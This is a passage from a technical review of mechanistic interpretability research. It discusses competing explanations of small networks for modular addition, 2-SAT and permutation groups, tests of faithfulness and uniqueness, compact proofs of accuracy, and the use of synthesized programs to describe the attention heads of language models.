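| Comparison with the network | Simple lists | Decision trees |
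|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Final answer | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple version predicts the network's answers better but its neurons worse, because the program's lists together cover all 32 assignments, making it a correct 2-SAT solver. It reproduces none of the network's errors and disagrees with the network only on those. An ordinary textbook solver would predict the final answers equally well.

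With the decision trees, two of the 32 assignments do not activate any neuron by themselves, so the program answers "unsatisfiable" when one of these is the only solution. The real network mostly gets such problems right. The simple lists match the network's outputs better and the trees match its neurons better, but neither version is fully accurate.

A problem counts as a match only if the program is right about all 34 neurons, so the better account's ε of 0.182 can reflect a low error rate on each neuron. If the errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.6%, compared with about 1.1% for the simple lists.

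The last step is weaker than these figures suggest because it relies on boosted values. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5 when they read the network, but set active neurons to 2 when they inserted the program's values. Without this boost, the network changed its answer on up to 24.9% of problems with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. In the program, one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", but the network adds up the neurons' contributions and sometimes needs several moderately active ones. Boosting the active neurons therefore makes the network behave more like the program.

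### Modular addition depends on the rounding

Palumbo and colleagues also checked the wave-based account that Nanda and colleagues gave of their network for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues had tested each step separately, but not the error that accumulates across the steps. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatch on the pairs held out from training, which gives an ε of 0.000335.

This result depends on how equality is defined for decimal numbers. Palumbo and colleagues rounded the sines and cosines in the first step to three decimal places. For the second step, they counted two sets of values as equal if swapping one for the other would change neither the program's answer nor the network's. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible result.

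The failure is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. The second step produces ten numbers, a sine and a cosine for each of five waves, and each must match after rounding. If each were off by 0.05, it would round differently about half the time, and only about one pair in a thousand would match on all ten. The successful test is lenient. It counts values as equal whenever they lead to the same answers, so a match on an internal step adds little to a match on the output. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between strict and lenient tests. Reporting the typical size of the error would have been more informative than either test.

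The maps must also be restricted, for the same reason as in an interchange intervention, and here they are restricted to linear maps. Suppose a network stores 1/x and the program stores x. A linear map cannot convert one into the other for three or more values of x, so the internal test detects the difference. If the map could compute 1/x, the test would miss that difference.

### The clock and the pizza

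Modular addition also provides a real example of a pair like f and g. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had fixed attention weights, so each position combined the tokens in the same proportions whatever the input. Both learned the task perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues argue that they used different algorithms.

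Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm, described by Nanda and colleagues, adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 10 and 10 is at 10, directly opposite 4. Both pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10. Other sums have other lines, so a network can find the sum by computing which line the midpoint is on. This requires averages and absolute values, which are easier for neurons to compute than products.

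The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

For one circle, the logits for a possible answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

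pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the order around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula does not depend on c, so it never changes which answer has the highest logit. The two formulas give the same answer for all 3,481 pairs of inputs, and a comparison of answers cannot tell them apart.

Zhong and colleagues used three other comparisons. One examined the correct answer's logit, which depends on the difference a − b in the pizza formula but not in the clock formula. They divided the spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A low ratio means that the difference accounts for most of the variation, which suggests the pizza formula. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

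They also measured how each logit would respond to a small change in the vector for a and to the same change in the vector for b. The pizza algorithm first averages the two vectors, so the responses should be identical. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the other.

Finally, they kept only one circle in the input vectors of the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the clock. The experiment also showed that the pizza method works poorly with one circle. The network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it was right on 91.4% of pairs, while the ordinary network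 was right on all pairs.

Many networks didn't fit either description neatly. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with intermediate kinds of attention and found some that seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

The distinction itself is now in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. They looked at the totals entering the neurons, before the nonlinear function. Most of these totals have the form

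cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that training chooses for each neuron. If the two shifts are equal, then everything that a group of neurons with the same w receives can be calculated from two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, doubled. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two original networks, and in both of them two numbers explained over 99% of the variation within a group. At this point the supposed clock network looked like a pizza too.

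In a later comparison of hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were much closer to each other than to a network that receives a and b separately. The measures from 2023 did not always separate the designs, but the measure based on responses to small changes still differed strongly between them on average, and a few neurons in the ordinary transformers carried waves of a + b. The evidence fits a family of networks that differ by degree at least as well as it fits a single shared algorithm.

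*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also treats the clock and the pizza as one algorithm at a more abstract level. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, for example roughly every fourth number, and the circles together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. The two networks do the same thing under this description, but not under one that includes how strongly each circle affects the output for a given pair of inputs. The claim that they run the same algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

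### How many explanations pass the usual tests?

Many different explanations may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits by ablation, removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and keeping the 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each gate's value always followed from the gates before it. A neuron can have more than one candidate label. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if it counts as on above a cutoff between 0 and 1, and an AND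 gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Some labels are inconsistent with later neurons, but an average of 536 consistent labellings remained per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network with interchange interventions. They tried one algorithm that checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and another that checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Both fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

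As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, probably because it left less spare capacity.

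These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and count two circuits separately even if they differ by one unnecessary connection. Exclusive-or also puts few constraints on an explanation, because it has only four basic inputs, to which the researchers added a little noise. But the two algorithms that both fitted perfectly do conflict, and preferring the smallest circuit would not settle which is right, since the researchers report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

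It is less clear how far this applies to language models, where nobody can list every explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) addresses a narrower question in pretrained models from three families by testing every subset of the neurons that a study would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative groups sufficient for the answer were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results also suggest that explanations of Pythia models are not unique, although much of the variation between the circuits was noise from extracting them.

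### Comparing two networks without explaining either

If many descriptions fit each network, comparing descriptions is a poor way to decide whether two networks work alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing the networks directly. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

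They approximate this by making variants of each network. They change or remove components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then measure how closely a linear map can convert one network's internal activations into another's. If networks A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be as likely to resemble B as to resemble A. If p is the share of comparisons in which a variant is closer to its own original, the score is

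congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

It is 1 when p is 0.5, meaning that the activations cannot be used to tell which network a variant came from, and 0 when every variant is closer to its own original.

For a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They turned the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, but averaged 0.43 among the different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Comparing only outputs would have shown almost no difference between any of them.

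On the IOI task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that each family uses a consistent circuit and that the two circuits differ. If the result is right, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger. But models in the same family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The hand-written programs are better evidence because Sun and Toneva varied the design within each group.

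A third experiment, which compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech, is harder to interpret. Congruity was higher for full stops and closing brackets than for words in general, as one would expect if predicting them depends mainly on grammar. However, congruity across all tokens was already 0.48, higher than between two different sorting methods.

Applying the method also requires knowing which components can be safely changed. For IOI, that information came from published circuits, so any mistake in those circuits carries over. A high score does not identify the shared algorithm.

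### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Some researchers think that a network runs a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this view requires evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so a second explanation that passes the same tests is a serious problem. A preference for simplicity may not help. The paper gives an example with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so no general preference could favour either.

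Others require only that an explanation predict what the network will do and help people control it. On this pragmatic view, two explanations that do both equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues, who describe both positions, compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions. They interpret the argument over Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways as a disagreement between the same two positions. One side wanted to know which route the network normally uses, while part of the other side's defence was that the direction still let people predict and change the output.

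Applying the pragmatic view requires listing the predictions that matter. Whether the exclusive-or network computes f or g doesn't matter to someone who will only run it on its four inputs, but it does to someone who wants to know what happens when both inputs are damaged. That person can find out by testing the network. Safety work is often closer to this second case, and two explanations that agree on every past test may disagree on inputs that nobody has tried.

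Requiring a unique explanation can also be too strict. GPT-2 Small has backup heads for IOI, and a network with two working routes contains two sufficient circuits. A complete explanation would describe both instead of choosing one as the mechanism. Several of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted might likewise all be true. Others give the same neuron two different meanings, which on the realist view cannot both be what the neuron represents.

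Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want a single answer. An explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, with causal evidence that anything it leaves out does not matter. They also recommend testing an explanation in several independent ways. They doubt that this will always leave only one explanation, and they accept that some networks may never have a uniquely correct one. When two explanations predict different results for some input or intervention, researchers can test that case next. When their predictions never differ, no experiment on the network can show which is correct, a question that remains open for the realist but not for the pragmatist.

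## What happened when three teams explained the same networks differently?

The networks have a single hidden layer, and their task has an exact mathematical description. Researchers could run every input and read every weight, but three teams still gave three different accounts of how such networks work. The first two supported their accounts with ablations and other interventions, and the third tried to turn the explanations into proofs.

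### Combining two permutations

A permutation rearranges a row of items. One permutation of four items reverses the row, so ABCD becomes DCBA. Another swaps the first and third items, so ABCD becomes CBAD. Swapping and then reversing turns ABCD into DABC. A single permutation that moves the last item to the front does the same, and mathematicians call it the product of the other two. The order matters, because reversing before swapping gives BCDA.

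The networks receive two permutations of five items and have to name their product. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and the teams trained on 40% of them. If x is the permutation applied first and y the one applied second, a typical network has 128 neurons of the form

nᵢ = max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

and the logit of each possible answer z is the sum of uᵢ(z)·nᵢ over all neurons, in some networks with a bias added. Each neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers: l for the first permutation, r for the second and u for the answer. An explanation has to say why these numbers give the right product the highest logit.

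### The first account: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their account on representations in the mathematical sense, which differs from the sense in which a component represents a quantity. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. Another assigns each permutation the 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that applies it to a list of five numbers. No permutation changes a list of five equal numbers, so one dimension is redundant. Removing it leaves the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

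According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks take three steps:

1. They look up the matrices of the two inputs.
2. They multiply these matrices, which gives the matrix of the product.
3. For each possible answer z, they multiply the result by the matrix of the permutation that undoes z, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the logit.

The third step works because the trace is largest when z is the right answer. With the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of items that end up where they started. If z is right, undoing it returns all five items to their places, so the trace is 5. Any other z leaves at most three items in place. In the standard representation, each trace is one lower.

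Chughtai and colleagues drew four kinds of evidence from one network. First, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Second, the input weights almost entirely used the 17 dimensions, out of a possible 120, that these two representations need. Third, seven neurons carried only the sign representation, 119 carried only the standard one and two were always off. The team could also recover the matrices of the product almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Fourth, they ran ablations, some of which appear in this table. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.79.

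| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the standard matrices of the product from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign of the product from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons with the matrix entries they are supposed to compute | 0.0000007 |
| Keep only the output weights that the account calls noise | 4.80 |

These results are strong by the usual standards. Removing what should be essential under the explanation destroys performance, and substituting the claimed intermediate values improves it. The researchers found the same pattern in transformers and in networks trained on six other groups (sets with a multiplication rule like that of permutations).

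They did not explain how the neurons carry out the second step, however. A neuron adds two numbers and replaces negative totals with zero, which is not multiplication. For the sign representation, where each matrix is just +1 or −1, they showed how a few neurons can do it. If s and t are the two signs, then

2st = max(0, s + t) + max(0, −s − t) − max(0, s − t) − max(0, t − s)

For the larger matrices, they expected that something similar would happen.

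### The second account: sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design and came to a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a set of permutations that contains the product of any two of its members and the permutation that undoes each member, such as the 24 permutations that leave the first item in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this example subgroup divide the 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where the first item ends up. Combining in the other order, with the subgroup that leaves the last item in place, gives five cosets that sort the permutations by which item ends up last.

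A neuron can use these two ways of sorting to test whether the product moves the first item to the last place. Suppose x moves the first item to place p, and y fills the last place with the item from place q. The product moves the first item to the last place only if p = q. The neuron assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts the value of q from the value of p, so the result is zero exactly when p = q.

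If p is 2 and q is 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron activates, and its output weights lower the logits of all answers that move the first item to the last place, relative to the other answers. If p is 2 and q is 1, the total is 2 − 4 = −2 and the neuron stays inactive, even though the places do not match. A second neuron with all the signs reversed covers these cases. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final places, a network can rule out every wrong answer. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups.

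Stander and colleagues found this pattern in the totals that enter the neurons. In the vast majority of neurons, each input's contribution to the total hardly varied within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the few neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. Chughtai and colleagues had already seen permutations cluster by coset in a two-dimensional plot of their network's input weights, but the plotting method involves randomness and they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

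Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions:

- Swapping l and r should ruin performance, because one list encodes where an item goes and the other where an item comes from.
- Reversing the signs of both lists should do no harm, because totals of zero stay at zero. Reversing only one should be disastrous.
- Replacing max(0, s) with the absolute value of s should help, because each neuron would then respond to every mismatch.
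- Noise that raises the totals should do more harm than noise that lowers them, because it activates neurons that should be silent.

All of these predictions came true. With the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their coset account equally well. The logits are the clearest example. The trace counts the items that the right answer and z send to the same place. A network that counts the cosets shared by the right answer and z, using the subgroups that fix one item, gets the same number. In this simplest case, the two accounts predict the same logits apart from a constant, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them. For other subgroups, Stander and colleagues prove a looser relationship between the two counts. The ablations do not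 distinguish the accounts either, because the same parts of the weights carry the representations and sort permutations into cosets.

They could not replicate the rest of the evidence. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the input weights serve as a lookup table for matrices or that the neurons multiply those matrices. Part of this disagreement may be about words. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that an observer can calculate the product's matrices from the neurons' activations, which is weaker than showing that the network multiplies matrices.

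Stander and colleagues also list observations that the matrix account does not predict. The neurons are constant on cosets, and replacing max(0, s) with the absolute value improves the networks. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation. Circuits for one particular subgroup behaved identically but used one representation in some networks and a different one in others, so the matrix account would count them as different circuits.

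This is good evidence that cosets describe something the matrix account leaves out. It does not show that the coset account is complete, and a network's neurons can be constant on cosets for more than one reason.

### The same interventions on a network without cosets

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, the third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the team that defended distributed alignment search), checked how much the interventions had established by repeating them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except the whole group and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

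| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input lists | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect went in the same direction. Replacing max(0, s) with the absolute value of s also lowered the loss in the addition networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. Since max(0, s) is half of s plus half of its absolute value, and the s/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, using the absolute value roughly doubles the logits. In a network that is nearly always right, larger logits raise the probability assigned to the right answers, which lowers the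 loss.

So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. The control depends on taking "coset" in its exact sense. The evenly spaced candidates in the more abstract account of modular addition resemble approximate cosets, so if that account is right, the two kinds of network may have more in common than the control allows for. Even then, the interventions could not show that the networks use the specific algorithm Stander and colleagues proposed.

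### How the neurons work together

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier teams correctly described single neurons but neither said precisely how the neurons combine. The matrix account treats the nonlinear step as a black box. The coset account requires each neuron's total to be zero for the right products. Many choices of l and r would satisfy this, and some of them would make the network fail. The coset account also barely describes the output weights and omits the bias.

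The structure they found is easiest to see for the standard representation, where their formula amounts to a system of penalties. As before, the network assigns a value to each of the five places, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. There is at least one neuron for every combination of a starting place and a final place, and all of them share these five values. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, the logit of z is proportional to

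−Σ max(0, v(p) − v(q))

where the sum runs over the five moves that z makes. For a move from place i to place j, p is the place to which x sends the item from i, and q is the place from which y takes the item that ends up in j.

If z is the right product, p equals q for every move and the penalty is zero. If z is wrong, p and q differ for at least two moves. Each of the five places appears once as p and once as q, so the five differences add up to zero, and at least one of them must be positive. Every wrong answer therefore receives a penalty, and with the values above, the smallest is 2.

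The penalty depends only on how z differs from the right answer, not on which permutations the network received. The margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer, is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs. This holds only if all the neurons in the circuit share the same values and the network covers every pair of places equally.

For other representations, sets of vectors take the place of the five items, and the representation's matrices only rearrange the vectors within each set, as permutations rearrange items. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights fit this description exactly when they belong to a single representation and are constant on cosets. The earlier teams had found these two properties, neither of which implies the other.

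The new account also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also has 4 × 4 matrices. This had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, who expected networks to learn simpler representations more often and measured simplicity by the size of the matrices. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation.

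### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof uses an explanation of a network's internals to establish a lower limit on the network's accuracy without running every input. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to take such shortcuts.

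Gross and colleagues developed the method on transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these, each with one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. Checking a model exhaustively means running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million.

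Their first shortcut uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer when the smaller numbers are all copies of one number, and also when they are all copies of another, it will be right when the two are mixed. So they only need to check sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other.

Proofs that need less computation rely on an idealised version of the network. For example, one can pretend that attention depends only on the size of each number, then calculate the largest effect that the ignored part could have. If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and the ignored part can change this margin by at most 7, the real network must also be right. If the ignored part could change it by 12, the proof must count the input as a possible error. Gross and colleagues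 compare this to replacing everything unexplained with the most harmful values, the opposite of optimal ablation.

| Proof | Accuracy proved, average | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check up to three values at a time | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Check two at a time, using more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

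The table shows the trade-off between computing time and tightness, which is how close the proven limit comes to the true accuracy. A better explanation should improve one with less loss in the other. Among proofs that took less computing time, the limits tended to be tighter for networks whose attention depended almost entirely on size, even when the proofs were of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for judging mechanistic explanations, values the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together and works on explanations found in any other way.

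A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the program that carries out the proof must give a valid limit for any explanation. A bad explanation only makes the limit lower. A faithfulness score, by contrast, can be high for a bad circuit.

### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and wrote one proof program for the coset account and another for their own. The program for their own account builds an idealised network that follows the penalty system exactly. The idealised margin is the same for every input, so the program can find it by running one input. For each input, the program then computes a bound on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, and counts the inputs where the idealised margin is larger than this bound.

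| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different outcomes. For about half of the networks, the program proved an accuracy close to 100%, and for the other half it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks did not fit their account. In some, the neurons of a circuit did not share the same values, and in others, some of the pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average limit was 91.7%.

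That last figure needs some care because the researchers looked for these problems after seeing which proofs had failed. But the problems are real features of the weights, and one of them was associated with higher losses and larger weights. The proof also relies on both conditions, so its failure on the other 45 networks is expected. Those networks had both properties the earlier teams described, and Wu and colleagues say that only the failed proofs made them realise their own understanding was incomplete.

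The new proof is only about three times as fast as running every input, and the 0.75 seconds don't include the time spent finding the explanation, which involved repeated attempts to group the neurons' vectors. The advantage should grow for larger groups if the number of neurons stays the same, since the time for exhaustive checking grows with the cube of the group's size and the time for the proof grows with its square. But the explanation fitted other groups less well, failing to describe 48% of networks trained on permutations of four items and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. The researchers also could not prove useful limits on the loss.

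### A good explanation with a weak proof

The 0% for cosets depends on the proof program as well as on the explanation, so it does not by itself refute the explanation. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal account into a program. Their program averages the weights within each coset and assumes the worst case for everything the account leaves open. On an example network, the idealised margins were positive but smaller than the error bounds. They accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessary, and that the coset account contains real insights that the 0% does not reflect.

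The work on the largest of four numbers shows how much the proof technique can matter. The last two rows of that table compare two techniques on the same networks. Both take about the same computing time, but one proves twice as much accuracy as the other. The cruder technique finds the worst case for each part of a sum separately. Suppose one part equals y and the other equals −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The sum is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −63, so the proof has to allow for a sum of −63. Before finding the worst cases, the better technique moves what the parts have in common into one of them.

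When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors in the real network were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Modular addition provides an even clearer case. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step for the pizza algorithm only by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. For one of the network's waves, the exact area is

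∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is the wave that gives the correct answer the highest logit. Each neuron has its own φ and supplies one rectangle. The first factor on the left is the neuron's response to the inputs, and the second is its effect on the logit of answer c. The weights fit this well. The shift in each neuron's output wave was almost exactly twice the shift in its input wave, as the formula requires, and the shifts were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

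Yip and colleagues then calculated an upper limit on the error without running the network on every pair of numbers. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the curve cannot move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. They added up the largest possible deviations, although many of them cancel in practice. The table gives the errors as a share of the average size of the area.

| Wave | Actual error | Proven limit |
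|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The sum of rectangles is accurate to within about 5%, but the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, so the last column alone could make the explanation look poor. In a wider check, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found 100 in which every neuron used the same main wave for its input and output. These networks contained 358 waves, and for 82% of them the actual errors were below 10%. The median proven limit in those cases was 40%.

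Their analysis also found that the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the network's logits, while the clock formula explained 98%, even though the network had the fixed attention that usually goes with the pizza method. The pizza formula fits less well because it leaves out a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, that most neurons also carry. This wave helps produce the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza method is weakest.

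### What a strong bound leaves open

A high limit is much better evidence than a low one, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal the mechanism. Running every input proves that all 100 permutation networks are essentially perfect, including the 45 that Wu and colleagues cannot explain. The evidence for an explanation comes from proving nearly the same figure with less computation, because the proof can skip inputs only if the network is close enough to its idealised version.

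Even then, the proof may be compatible with more than one description. The idealised network only has to be close enough to the real one that the right answer still scores highest, so the two can differ considerably if the margin is large. The idealised network can also be described in several ways. One person could describe the penalty system as comparing places, another as testing cosets, and a third as a calculation with 4 × 4 matrices, all using the same weights and the same proof. They would disagree about the mechanism only if they also made different claims about the intermediate steps. For example, they might disagree about whether the network computes the whole matrix of the product before it scores any answers, which a proof about accuracy does not test.

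## What standard can explanations of large language models meet?

Researchers could check explanations of the permutation networks so thoroughly because those networks had one exactly defined task and only 14,400 possible inputs. A large language model has neither advantage. An equivalence test compares a program with the network, so it doesn't require the right answers, but somebody still has to write the program. Candidate methods for combining permutations come from mathematics, but nobody has a candidate method for continuing any text a person might type, and nobody could list everything such a program would have to cover.

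A large language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, so a random sample would reveal little about the texts people write. A sample of real text is more useful, but it can put an upper bound on the mismatch rate only for text of the same kind.

A faithful program may also be too long to read. The code that runs a language model, together with its billions of weights, is already a faithful program, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Even for a four-layer transformer with one simple task, the program Huang and colleagues produced was 16 million lines long. Any readable explanation of a large model has to leave something out. Researchers have therefore settled for less than a full test: they explain single parts of a model, study a more readable substitute,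 train models to be readable, or concentrate on one narrow task.

### Programs in place of attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe all 1,664 attention heads of four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B) with short Python programs. For each head, they gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the head's attention weights on simple stories and asked for code that predicts the weights from the text alone. They let Claude revise each program once, using the program's best and worst predictions. The full set of programs cost about $150.

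They scored a program by its overlap with the real head:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is a real attention weight, Â is the program's prediction, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The smaller values add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 67%. With the best program in the library for each head, the average overlap was 69% in GPT-2 Small, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. For 95.8% of GPT-2 Small's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head.

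Hayes and colleagues then put the programs' weights into the models, starting with the heads that the programs matched most closely. At best, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16%. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15 nats per token. Programs from the wrong category, such as one that tracks grammar used in place of one that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

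It is more revealing to compare replacing heads with programs to deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3B, the programs did less damage than deletion at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the two did equal damage until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues think that these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing, so any harmless replacement would work. On six question-answering benchmarks, programs and deletion gave nearly the same scores until about half of GPT-2 Small's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were replaced. The share of heads that programs can replace is therefore a poor measure of how much of the computation they explain.

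The programs also predict only where a head attends, while the original model still computes what the head copies from there. Because the programs take the text as input and not the residual stream, they leave out how the head finds the right position. A program could predict perfectly where the later head of the induction circuit attends without including the early head that the later one depends on.

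### A more readable substitute

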